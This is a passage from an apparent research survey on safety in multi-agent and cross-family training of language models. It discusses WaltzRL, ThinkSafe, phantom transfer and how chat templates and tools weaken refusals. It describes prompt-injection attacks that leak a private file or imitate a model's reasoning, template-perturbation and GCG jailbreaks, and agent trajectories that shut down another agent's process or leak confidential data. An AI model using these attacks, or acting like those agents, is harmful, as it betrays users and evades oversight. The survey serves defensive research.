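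Adapting to a partner can also be a weakness. In Overcooked, one of the agents that Zhang and colleagues trained adjusted to its partner's apparent skill. It put an onion in the nearest pot and relied on a skilled partner to add another, but completed a soup itself when its partner seemed less skilled. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) gives a language-model agent a similar ability by having it estimate how deeply its partner reasons about others. This agent coordinated better than the others tested when paired with two partners that weren't language models. If a defender checked competent-seeming partners less carefully, an attacker could exploit this by appearing competent. Jha and colleagues raise a related concern about their own method, noting that nobody has studied whether similar training could produce a machine able to harm people it has never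 met.

A language model's partners can also act in far more ways than partners in Overcooked. An Overcooked player chooses from six actions at each step, while a 100-word message drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible forms. Most are nonsense, but no pool can cover the rest, so a defender has to generalize from examples even if the pool is very large.

Shared training data partly makes up for this. In one of Hayler and colleagues' Hanabi variants, programs written by different models coordinated almost perfectly because they independently chose the same alphabetical rule. Reinforcement learning methods that can't use the meaning of labels take a safer, lower-scoring option in that variant. In a second variant, the best solution contradicted alphabetical order, and the models split between the two. Shared habits can therefore make a test with several model families look harder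 than it is. They can also help attackers, which may be part of why AdvGRPO's attacker worked nearly as well on three unfamiliar families as on its training target.

The cost of a mistake is the largest difference. A misunderstanding in Overcooked loses a soup, but an agent that leaks a password can't make up for it by doing the next 50 tasks well. In Cat & Dog, if a wrong guess costs P points instead of 10, using the light pays only when

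p > (5 + P) / (10 + P)

When the penalty P is 10, partners must share a convention more than 75% of the time for it to be worth using. When P is 1,000, they must share it more than 99.5% of the time, so a convention shared 95% of the time is useful in the first game but too risky in the second. Zero-shot coordination scores rarely include a penalty as large as 1,000, so a method can rank first on them and still be a poor choice for safety.

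### WaltzRL and the cooperative case

In WaltzRL, the cooperative method from *The Alignment Waltz*, the feedback agent labels each of the conversation agent's answers as unsafe, an unnecessary refusal, or neither. If it finds a problem, it sends advice, and the conversation agent writes a new answer. The experiments allow one round of advice. Both agents start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and train on adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and harmless but borderline prompts from OR-Bench.

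The conversation agent's reward, R_c, is 1 for an answer that is neither unsafe nor an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's reward is:

R_f = α · (R_c after − R_c before) · R_label + λ · R_label + γ · R_format

R_label is 1 if both of its labels match an automatic judge's, and R_format is 1 if its output has the right structure. The constants α, λ and γ weight each part. The difference in parentheses is the *dynamic improvement reward*, which encourages advice that turns a bad answer into a good one. It depends on how the conversation agent responds, so it changes as that agent learns.

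Training has two stages. In the first, the conversation agent is frozen while the feedback agent learns to label answers. In the second, both agents learn, and λ is set to 0 because most answers are good by then and the feedback agent could overfit to labeling everything as fine.

The formula is meant to deduct a point when the feedback agent's advice spoils a good answer, but this penalty never applies. The agent gives advice on a good answer only when its label is wrong, and a wrong label makes R_label 0, which cancels the penalty. So nothing in the second-stage reward discourages unneeded advice. This may be why the feedback agent intervened on 43.1% of OR-Bench prompts after both stages, compared with 29.9% after the first alone.

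The table shows failure rates in percent. The first two columns of numbers cover harmful answers to adversarial prompts, and the last two cover refusals of harmless ones. No training prompts came from FORTRESS. The filter, Llama Guard 4, replaces any answer it flags with a refusal.

| System | WildJailbreak, harmful | FORTRESS, harmful | OR-Bench, refused | FORTRESS, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
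| Untrained model | 39.0 | 40.4 | 45.3 | 6.0 |
| Untrained model + filter | 16.0 | 11.0 | 48.7 | 11.0 |
| One model with reinforcement learning | 13.2 | 22.8 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| One trained model + filter | 7.3 | 8.4 | 20.7 | 9.2 |
| Two untrained models | 19.4 | 17.0 | 18.3 | 7.0 |
| Standard advice from correct labels | 10.6 | 10.4 | 28.2 | 5.0 |
| WaltzRL | 4.6 | 6.2 | 9.9 | 5.4 |

WaltzRL gives the fewest harmful answers on both datasets without the extra refusals that the filter causes. Its advantage over training one model is larger on FORTRESS (6.2% harmful answers compared with 22.8%), so the safety gain carries over to prompts from a new source. The reduction in refusals is large on OR-Bench but harder to judge on FORTRESS, where the untrained model rarely refused harmless prompts.

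Standard advice based on the correct labels reduced unnecessary refusals much less than WaltzRL did. The researchers conclude that a model needs an explanation before it will answer a request that looks risky. General abilities barely changed, and the feedback agent stepped in on 6.7% of everyday requests, down from 42.6% before training.

WaltzRL is a cooperative case of partner-specific training, as the researchers acknowledge, because its feedback agent learns to persuade one particular model. Some of the agent's habits might transfer, since it sometimes writes out the desired answer as a quotation, which any model could follow. Others might depend on how Llama models respond to feedback.

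Keeping the conversation agent frozen throughout raised harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 4.6% to 8.1% and refusals on OR-Bench from 9.9% to 22.4%. Training it may have helped because the two agents adapted to each other, or only because the conversation agent itself improved. Pairing agents from separate WaltzRL runs would help distinguish these explanations.

WaltzRL deploys its conversation agent and feedback agent together, so neither faces a new partner unless a developer replaces the other. The conversation agent has also learned to act on advice to stop refusing, which could be dangerous if a hostile model took the feedback agent's place. The published tests don't cover that case.

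### Whether varied tasks are enough

Varying an agent's tasks, as Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) varied the kitchen instead of the partner, may not be enough to make the agent safe on new tasks. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that doing a new task safely can be harder to learn than just doing it.

Their theory uses a simple control problem. A system in state x moves to state Ax + Bu + Dw after action u and disturbance w, and the agent incurs a loss of xᵀQx + uᵀRu at each step. The matrix Q defines the task by setting which deviations are penalized. Each Q has a best rule for choosing actions, u = K(Q)x. The unsafe version of K is the best rule if disturbances are harmless noise, and the safe version is the best rule if they are the worst possible within a fixed limit.

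Slutzky and colleagues compare the two versions' *Lipschitz constants*, which measure the most that K can change per unit change in Q. A larger constant makes it harder to infer the right behavior on a new task from known ones. If the constant is L and the nearest training task is a distance d away, copying that task's answer can be wrong by up to L·d. If L is five times larger, keeping the same worst-case error takes training tasks five times closer together, which means 125 times as many if tasks vary along three dimensions.

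Under three technical conditions, they prove that:

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [ ‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖) ] · Lip(K_unsafe)

Here ‖A‖ measures how much of the current state carries over to the next, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the extremes of A, B and R line up. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖), which equals 5 when ‖A‖ is 1/30. The conditions also allow ‖A‖ to be 0.2, but then the factor is below 1 and the theorem no longer implies that safety is harder. In simulations, the safe version consistently had the larger constant, even when the conditions failed.

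They then trained agents to imitate a teacher that followed safety requirements or one that ignored them. A small neural network learned to fly a simulated quadcopter to different targets. Its safe teachers either avoided banned regions or withstood disturbances. In a second experiment, Llama-3.2-1B learned from GPT-5.2 how to do customer-management tasks in a simulated browser. The safe version of GPT-5.2 followed rules such as telling the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses. The table shows how far each agent's actions were from its teacher's.

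| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids banned regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer management | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer management | Follows safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The customer-management result is more relevant to language models. On new tasks, the error rose by 7% with the unsafe teacher and by 57% with the safe one, although the two were nearly equal on training tasks. The quadcopter result is a weaker example of execution generalizing while safety doesn't, because the error on new targets was about 75 times higher even with the unsafe teacher.

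These errors measure distance from a teacher, not how often an agent did something dangerous. Slutzky and colleagues also used only imitation learning and varied the tasks but not the partners, while CEC uses reinforcement learning and lets an agent practice in billions of kitchens, so their results don't refute the hope that varied environments can replace varied partners. But CEC's evidence is mostly cooking scores and players' ratings, which measure execution and cooperation. A language model trained the same way could complete new tasks with new partners and still fail to warn the user when it should.

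## Training on messages from one model family and meeting another

In safety training, the messages the defender receives and the replies it learns to give often both come from its own model family. In Self-RedTeam, a single model writes both, and the attackers in AdvGame and AgentSafeEvo start from the defender's base model or a closely related one. After deployment, the defender still writes its own replies, but the messages can come from any family.

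### Why models write their own safety data

A stronger outside model can write better refusals, but training a model to imitate it can damage that model's other abilities. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model write its own training data. A frozen copy of the model answers harmful requests that have an instruction to refuse added to them, and harmless requests without that instruction. A safety classifier discards unsafe answers, and the model trains on the rest. The method assumes that the model can already recognize harmful requests and needs only an instruction to refuse them.

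Part of their argument is mathematical. Let p be the model's distribution of answers to a prompt, α the share that the classifier accepts, and p⁺ the distribution of accepted answers. For any other source r whose answers all pass the classifier:

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The KL divergence measures how different r is from what the model would have written. The first term is the same for every source, and the second is zero only if r equals p⁺. So of all the data that passes the classifier, the model's own accepted answers require the smallest change. This holds exactly only for harmless requests, because the instruction to refuse changes the answers to harmful requests.

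On Qwen3-4B, ThinkSafe cut harmful answers on HarmBench from 38.2% to 9.6%, while the average score on four reasoning tests rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on each other's safety data. The DeepSeek model became safer, but both models got worse at reasoning, Qwen by 22.6 percentage points. Reasoning declined even though DeepSeek had built its model by fine-tuning one from the Qwen family.

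The method that makes the smallest change isn't always the safest. STAR-1 trains on 1,000 examples from a larger teacher model. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, it had a lower combined rate of harmful answers and unnecessary refusals than ThinkSafe (13.6% compared with 19.1%), but it reduced the model's reasoning ability more.

### How another family's messages differ

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, had twelve models answer the questions in Dolly, a public dataset that also has human answers. The table shows the average length of four smaller models' answers and how hard those answers were for Llama-3.1-8B to predict, measured by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 3 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step.

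| Writer | Average length (tokens) | Median perplexity for Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 248 | 1.32 |
| Falcon-3-10B | 165 | 2.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 254 | 2.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 184 | 3.15 |
| People | 79 | 7.04 |

Qwen's answers are about as long as Llama's but much harder for Llama to predict, so length isn't the main difference. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this with a classifier that could still tell which model wrote a text when prompts controlled the length and format. Shuffling the words barely hurt its accuracy.

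Models from the same family are more alike, though not identical. The same classifier told four sizes of Qwen2.5 apart 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A classifier in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) identified the family with 80.4% accuracy and the exact model with 49.6%. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024), detectors trained on one model's text caught almost as much text from other models in the same family as from that model, but the share they caught fell by 62 percentage points on other families.

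Differences in persuasion are harder to establish. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles et al., 2025) trained attackers from two families against the same small Qwen model. About 87% of the Qwen attacker's prompts got a harmful answer, compared with 97% of the Llama attacker's. But the Llama attacker was twice the size of the Qwen attacker, so the gap may have little to do with family. Attackers also drift from their own family's style during training. Liu and colleagues found that the original model assigned much lower probability to prompts from the attacker trained with Self-RedTeam than to its own, so self-play does give the defender some unfamiliar wording.

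Reasoning traces differ too. ThinkSafe's training data for Qwen3-1.7B, which includes reasoning, had a perplexity of 1.55 for that model, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1's data. None of these studies compares the mistakes that different families make. A defender that has only seen its own family's mistakes, such as a particular kind of malformed tool call, may miss those of another family.

### Bounding the failure rate on new messages

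Let P be the distribution of training messages, Q the distribution of messages from the new family, and f(x) the probability that the defender fails on message x. Its failure rates are:

e = Σ P(x) f(x) in training, and e′ = Σ Q(x) f(x) with the new family.

The *total variation distance* measures how much P and Q differ, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no messages in common:

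TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The difference between the failure rates is Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) f(x). Since f(x) is never more than 1, this sum can't exceed the total of Q(x) − P(x) over the messages that are more common under Q. That total equals the distance, so:

e′ ≤ e + TV(P, Q)

With a training failure rate of 0.02 and a distance of 0.5, the new rate is at most 0.52.

A second bound applies if no message is more than M times as likely under Q as under P. Each term of the sum then grows by a factor of at most M:

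e′ ≤ M · e

With M = 10, the new failure rate is at most 0.20.

Each bound can be reached. Suppose a defender handles every kind of message except one, which always defeats it and makes up 2% of its training messages. If the new family uses that kind in 52% of its messages, the distance is 0.5 and the defender fails 52% of the time. If the new family uses it in 20%, 10 times the training rate, the defender fails 20% of the time. If the new family never uses it, the defender never fails. A distance of 0.5 therefore allows any failure rate from 0 to 52%.

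Summing the distance over all possible messages is infeasible, but a classifier's accuracy gives a lower bound on it. On an equal mix of messages from P and Q, the best possible classifier is right (1 + TV)/2 of the time. If any classifier reaches 90% on that mix, the distance is at least 0.8, and the first bound can't guarantee a failure rate below 82%. Classifiers identify model families easily enough that distances this large are plausible.

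The second bound has a similar problem with long messages. If each token in a 200-token message is 5% more likely under Q than under P, the whole message is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, times as likely. M must be at least that large, so the bound gives no guarantee even if the training failure rate is one in 10,000.

These bounds are loose because they include every difference in style, even those that don't affect safety. If the defender's failures depended only on the attacker's tactic, a developer could compare how often each family uses each tactic and get a much smaller distance. But someone would first have to show that the failures depend on nothing else. Both bounds also assume that f stays the same, but a new scaffold could change it. An attacker that adapts to the defender can also shift Q toward the defender's weaknesses.

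The first bound works better when the two distributions are close. ThinkSafe's classifier changes the distribution of answers to a harmless request by a distance of exactly 1 − α, where α is the share of answers it accepts. If it accepts 97%, the share of correct answers in the training data is within 3 percentage points of the original model's. This guarantee covers only the data, and imperfect training can add further error.

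### One source of training data or several

Mixing model families in the training data seems like a natural way to prepare a model for new families. Schaffelder and Gatt tested a version of this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1 models on answers to the Dolly questions, written either by one Llama model or by four models of similar size, including Llama. They ran this comparison with small, medium and large models writing the answers.

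They then combined 40 harmful requests with 28 published jailbreak prompts. The table shows the percentage of seriously harmful answers from Llama-3.1-70B after each kind of training. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 14.1%.

| Size of the models that wrote the data | Llama only | Four families |
|---|---|---|
| Small (5–15 billion parameters) | 64.1 | 39.6 |
| Medium (50–150 billion) | 21.9 | 28.8 |
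| Large (400 billion or more, or undisclosed) | 30.1 | 50.8 |

When small models wrote the training data, mixed data did much less damage than data from one family, but when medium or large models wrote it, mixed data did more damage. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which trained only on data from small models, shows the same pattern as the first row, with 66.3% for Llama-only data and 59.4% for mixed data. The model being trained is the same in all three rows, so the reversal follows the size of the models that wrote the data.

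Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models from different families may give conflicting signals about what to refuse, but didn't test this. They also acknowledge that the mixed data differs in style and safety behavior as well as in the number of sources. The judge was Llama-3.1-70B itself, which could have affected the scores.

Mixed data did help the models predict unfamiliar text. When large models wrote the training answers, Llama-3.1-70B's perplexity on human-written answers was 4.86 after training on mixed data and 5.71 after training on Llama data, yet the model trained on mixed data gave more harmful answers. Familiarity with varied writing therefore doesn't guarantee safety. The experiment doesn't show that mixed-family *safety* data would do harm, because Dolly consists of ordinary questions. It also varied who wrote the answers the model imitated, not who wrote the messages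 it had to resist.

### Traits that survive filtering

Training a model to imitate another family's text can also pass on that family's habits. In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. In early experiments, this did not happen when the student and teacher had different base models.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, showed that a related effect does cross families. They prompted a teacher to favor a target, such as a country or a politician, while it answered ordinary questions, then filtered out references to the target. After training on 20,000 answers from a Gemma teacher prompted to favor Ronald Reagan, Llama-3.1-8B named him as a favorite in 74% of tests and Qwen3-14B in 96%, compared with 0% after training on clean data. A newer Gemma model reached only 6%. Rewriting every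 answer with a third model didn't reliably remove the effect.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) extended this to agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 *trajectories*, sequences of tool calls and their results, in which an agent sometimes did something harmful, such as shutting down another agent's process. In a second version, Gemini removed the harmful actions. A third version was harmless from the start. Dixit fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on each version and tested whether the resulting model would leak confidential information in a simulated workplace. The table also includes harmless trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples.

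| Training data | Leaked information (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6 |
| ToolACE | 7.3 |
| Claude, harmless from the start | 11.0 |
| Gemini, harmless from the start | 15.5 |
| Gemini, harmful actions removed | 24.6 |
| Gemini, harmful actions included | 24.9 |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference, while starting with harmless trajectories lowered the rate by about 9 percentage points. The adversarial intent must therefore have left traces in the remaining steps. Dixit checked the tool names and found nothing suspicious, but couldn't tell whether the traces were in the choice of words or in the order of the steps. The filter may also have been weak, since Gemini was filtering its own output.

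Training on harmless trajectories from Gemini led to more leaks than training on Claude's for the same tasks, although the confidence intervals nearly overlap. Each test used a single prompt, and there was only one student model. The leaking result is strong for this setup, but it may not extend to other kinds of misbehavior. A separate set of scheming tests found no misbehavior before or after training.

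Phantom transfer is mainly a risk for text that a model is trained to write. A developer who adds an outside model as the attacker in self-play, but trains the defender only on the defender's own replies, would avoid teaching the defender to imitate the attacker. Training on the outside model's replies is riskier, even after filtering.

### Whether models recognize and favor their own family

A defender might treat messages from its own family differently if it could recognize them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports an implicit form of recognition. Five chat models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts, and the researchers measured each model's uncertainty about the next token as it read every model's answers. Each model was most certain when reading its own answers. For Llama-3.1-70B, this held even when its answers were in the user's turn,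 where a partner's message might appear.

The effect was absent in the base model, which had no chat training. It was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion, so the small models in most co-training experiments probably show less of it. The study compared a model's own text with text from other families, so it doesn't show whether models also recognize text from closely related models.

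Models do much worse when asked directly which model wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), they had ten models to choose from, and their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier results as mixed, with some models recognizing their own text better than chance.

The evidence that models prefer text from their own family is also mixed. An earlier study had five models choose between human and model-written descriptions of the same product, research paper or film. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed 21,828 of these choices to test whether models chose their own descriptions more often than other models did. The average difference was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only pair from one developer, showed no extra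 preference for each other's text. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people did so 36% of the time.

The analysis could have missed a preference smaller than about 3 points, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also discloses running a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. The studies of models as judges that Żatuchin reviews do find family effects. In one, judges from four open-weight families favored models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no judge scored its own answers.

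Training data can change these preferences. Schaffelder and Gatt measured how much more highly Llama-3.1-8B rated its own summaries than those from other sources, on a scale where 0 means no preference. The score fell from 0.26 to 0.19 after training on Llama data, 0.16 after training on mixed data, and about zero after training on human data. A stated identity may matter as well. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to favor the name of whichever model they are told they are.

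None of these studies tests whether a defender that prefers its own family's summaries is also more likely to comply with that family's harmful requests. The bias could matter more in the judge used for training. If a Qwen judge favors Qwen replies, for example, a Qwen defender may look safer in training than it would to a judge from another family.

### Same-family and mixed-family attackers

No published experiment appears to have compared same-family with mixed-family attacker data in safety training while keeping the number and strength of the attacks the same.

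*Active Attacks* comes closest to this setting. Its attacker, Qwen2.5-1.5B, searches for prompts that make a target model misbehave. The algorithm periodically trains the target to refuse the prompts found so far, then restarts the attacker, which has to find new weaknesses. Yun and colleagues used 1,024 of the resulting prompts to train nine larger Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with each model writing its own refusals. The trained models resisted 97.5% to 99.4% of the test attacks, and the Llama and Gemma models did no worse than the Qwen models.

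Prompts from the same search without the target updates worked less well. After training on them, the three Qwen models resisted 66% of attacks on average, the three Llama models 75% and the three Gemma models 89%. The Gemma models may have been more resistant to begin with, but there's no sign that prompts written by a Qwen model protect only Qwen models. However, the test attacks also came from Qwen attackers, so the experiment varied the defender's family but not the attacker's. It also had no mixed-family pool.

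Other studies show that the source of the attacks matters, but they don't isolate the effect of model family. *CHASE* (2026) trained the same defender with the same procedure on two sets of attacks. Training on attacks from its own reinforcement-learning attacker reduced attack success by an average of 43.2%, compared with 28.6% for training on attacks collected from PAIR. The PAIR-trained defender did well against PAIR but much worse against attacks that work differently.

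*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained a multi-turn attacker against both gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker succeeded 89.6% of the time on average against Qwen models not seen in training, more than attackers trained against a single target. Exposure to several families thus seems to help attackers generalize, but this experiment didn't train a defender.

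## How message formats and role tokens change refusals

A partner from another model family changes the wording of the messages a defender reads. The scaffold controls how those messages are presented, and it can weaken a refusal even when their wording stays the same. The DrugAgent scaffold, which made GPT-5.2 far more likely to give harmful chemistry help, changed the prompt, the tools and the instructions at once. Narrower experiments change one of these at a time, sometimes by a single token.

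### Four ways to deliver one message

Suppose another agent in the purchasing system described earlier sends the assistant this message: "The supplier has confirmed the price. Please order 400 units today." The assistant's scaffold has to fit the message into a *chat template*, the fixed layout in which the model learned to read conversations. A template separates speakers with *role tokens*, special tokens that mark text as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. The scaffold can fit the message into the template in at least four ways.

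| Delivery | What surrounds the words | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| User turn | Markers that open and close a user's turn | An outside request that needs a response |
| Tool result | Markers for a tool's output, usually after the model's own tool call | Information to use, not an order |
| Quoted transcript | Ordinary text, such as the sender's name, inside a longer user turn | The user is passing on what somebody else wrote |
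| Assistant turn | Markers that open and close the model's own turn | The model wrote this earlier |

The words are the same in all four rows, but the model reads a single sequence of tokens, and the role tokens are part of it. If a stands for everything before the message m, and b for everything after it, the model computes

P(reply | a, m, b)

Each way of delivering a message changes the tokens before it (a), the tokens after it (b), or both. Changing a also changes how the model represents the message, because each token's vector depends on the tokens before it. For example, "order 400 units" gets different vectors after a tool marker than after a user marker. Because the model can only look backward, the tokens in b can collect information from the whole message, while those in a hold none. The model starts its reply from the last token in b.

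### The tokens where a refusal forms

Two papers showed that refusals are fragile where the template ends and the model's answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which helps explain why attacks on those tokens work. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) found that adding one character to the end of the template can undo a model's refusals. Of the eight open models in that study, only four had papers describing the template used in fine-tuning, and only five came with a ready-made template file, so a developer connecting such a model to a new scaffold could easily get the template slightly wrong.

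Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for where in the input a refusal appears. They gave three chat models harmful requests from AdvBench, with and without the special tokens that normally follow the request. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

| Model | With the tokens after the request | Without them |
|---|---|---|
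| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100.0 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 98.0 | 81.3 |

They then compared the models' internal vectors at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the template. At each position, they averaged the vectors of harmful requests that the model refused and those of harmless requests that it accepted. The score s shows which average a vector h is closer to:

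s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

Harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to refused harmful requests at the end of the request, but closer to accepted harmless ones at the end of the template. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. So the end of the request mainly encodes whether the request is harmful, and the end of the template mainly encodes whether the model will refuse.

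To check this, Zhao and colleagues edited the vectors directly. They added a question to each harmless request, asking whether it could cause harm. Pushing the vectors in the "harmful" direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. Pushing them in the "refusal" direction left the answer at no, although the same push makes a model refuse an ordinary request.

A model can therefore represent a partner's message as harmful and still comply with it if the tokens where its refusal normally forms are missing or different. However, removing those tokens is not the same as replacing a user marker with a tool marker. The refusal rates also come from matching set phrases such as apologies, so some of the lost refusals may be harmless replies that don't use those phrases.

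Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, call this dependence *template-anchored safety alignment*. They found it in six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each attention head, one of the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens, they measured how strongly the last input token attends to a given region:

δ = (average attention on harmful requests) − (average attention on harmless requests)

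When a request was harmful, the model's attention shifted from the request to the template tokens after it. Copying internal vectors from a harmless request into a harmful one made the model more likely to comply when they replaced vectors in the template region than when they replaced vectors in the request. Changes to the template region alone were enough to get harmful answers, even though the text of the requests stayed the same.

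Leong and colleagues also tried to reduce this dependence without retraining the model. Classifiers that had learned to detect harm at the template positions could also detect it while the model was writing its answer. The researchers used these classifiers to steer the model away from harmful text during this stage, which made attacks succeed less often.

### Which speaker the model detects

Role tokens are also supposed to limit a speaker's authority. A model should follow a user's instructions but treat a tool's output as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of the difference in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical web text in five kinds of role token and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to identify the role from a model's internal vectors. Because the text was the same each time, the probe could only learn what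 the role tokens changed.

They then applied the probes to user messages from 200 real conversations in four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When a tool marker replaced the user marker, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user. The probability for a tool, the correct answer, never exceeded 20%, so the way a text was written affected the probes' output more than its label did.

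This confusion also predicted which attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a private file through a web page, the success rate rose from 2% for the commands the probe rated least like a user's to 70% for those it rated most like a user's. Attacks that imitate the model's own private reasoning succeeded against agents 56% to 70% of the time, while ordinary injected commands succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. In a chat test, rewriting the same false reasoning in a different style cut its success rate from 61% to 10%.

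Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections by recognizing familiar attacks rather than by tracking who is speaking. After training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted nearly all injections that imitated its reasoning, so recognition may be an effective defense. That result doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 tracks roles any better. The probe evidence covers only four open-weight models, and finding information in a model's vectors with a probe doesn't prove that the model uses it.

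Messages from partner models are a hard case because a language model usually writes them in the style of a user or an assistant. Delivering such a message as a tool result probably gives less protection than the label suggests. In a quoted transcript, only ordinary words identify the speaker. Ye and colleagues found that claims about who wrote a text also change the role the probe detects, and an attacker can make such claims.

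Role labels can still have a large effect, though the effect varies by model. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that their search results couldn't answer, along with an instruction to abstain that came either in the prompt or from the search tool. The table shows how often the agents abstained, in percent.

| Agents | No direction | Direction in the prompt | Direction from the tool |
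|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4 | 32.3 | 83.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.4 | 17.3 | 3.2 |

The Claude models fall on both sides, so model family doesn't explain the difference. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 may have learned to disregard instructions in tool results, which would protect them from injected commands. But this could also make them ignore a cooperative partner's warning if the scaffold delivers it as a tool result. The study used unanswerable questions, not harmful ones, so it doesn't show how the models would treat a safety warning.

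### The same request in chat and with tools

Access to tools weakens refusals even when the harmful request comes directly from the user. *AgentHarm* (2024) rewrote its agent tasks so that a model could answer them in chat, and GPT-4o and the Claude models it tested refused the chat versions more often. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared the two settings on 384 matched sets of harmful requests per model. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 11% (Command-R-7B) and 54% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call in the matched run with tools. Because this comparison includes only requests that the model refused in chat, its general tendency to refuse can't explain the result.

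Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the steps between chat and tool use. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests from AgentHarm under several conditions. The table shows refusal rates in percent for four of them:

- **Chat:** no tools and no special instructions.
- **Agent prompt:** a system prompt that encourages tool use, but no tools.
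- **Tools visible:** the tools are available, but the model has to answer in ordinary text.
- **Told to act:** the tools are available and the model has to carry out the request.

| Model | Chat | Agent prompt | Tools visible | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
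| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

The agent prompt alone had little effect on refusals. Visible tools lowered refusal rates in every model, by 6 to 39 points compared with chat, and the instruction to act lowered them further. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, since refusal rates fell more in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-8B, but less in Llama-3.1-70B than in Llama-3.1-8B.

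Some of the first drop in refusals, from chat to visible tools, could come from a change in how refusals were counted. A classifier judged the chat replies, while in the tool conditions a program checked for calls to the tools that the harmful task needs. The second drop, from visible tools to the instruction to act, uses the same measure throughout and is larger than the first in six of the eight models.

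Rodríguez and colleagues could detect harmfulness in the models' internal vectors both with and without tools, but the signal had to be much stronger before a model with tools refused a request. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal are separate. In seven of the models, Rodríguez and colleagues also disabled the neurons that contributed most to the harm signal in each setting. The signal in a given setting was damaged more by disabling that setting's top neurons than by disabling the other's.

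Refusals in chat and in tool use therefore rely on partly different neurons, so refusal training in chat may not fully carry over to tool use. For requests that a model refused in both settings, the GCG attack also broke the refusal with tools more often and in fewer steps. GPT-Red's attacks carried over to an unfamiliar scaffold, but refusals learned in chat seem to carry over less reliably.

### Harmless training can damage refusals in one format

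In *knowledge distillation*, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested how the message format in this training affects the student's refusals. They distilled three students, each from a larger model in its own family, on the harmless questions in Dolly. The training loss was

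L = (1 − α) L_CE + α L_KD

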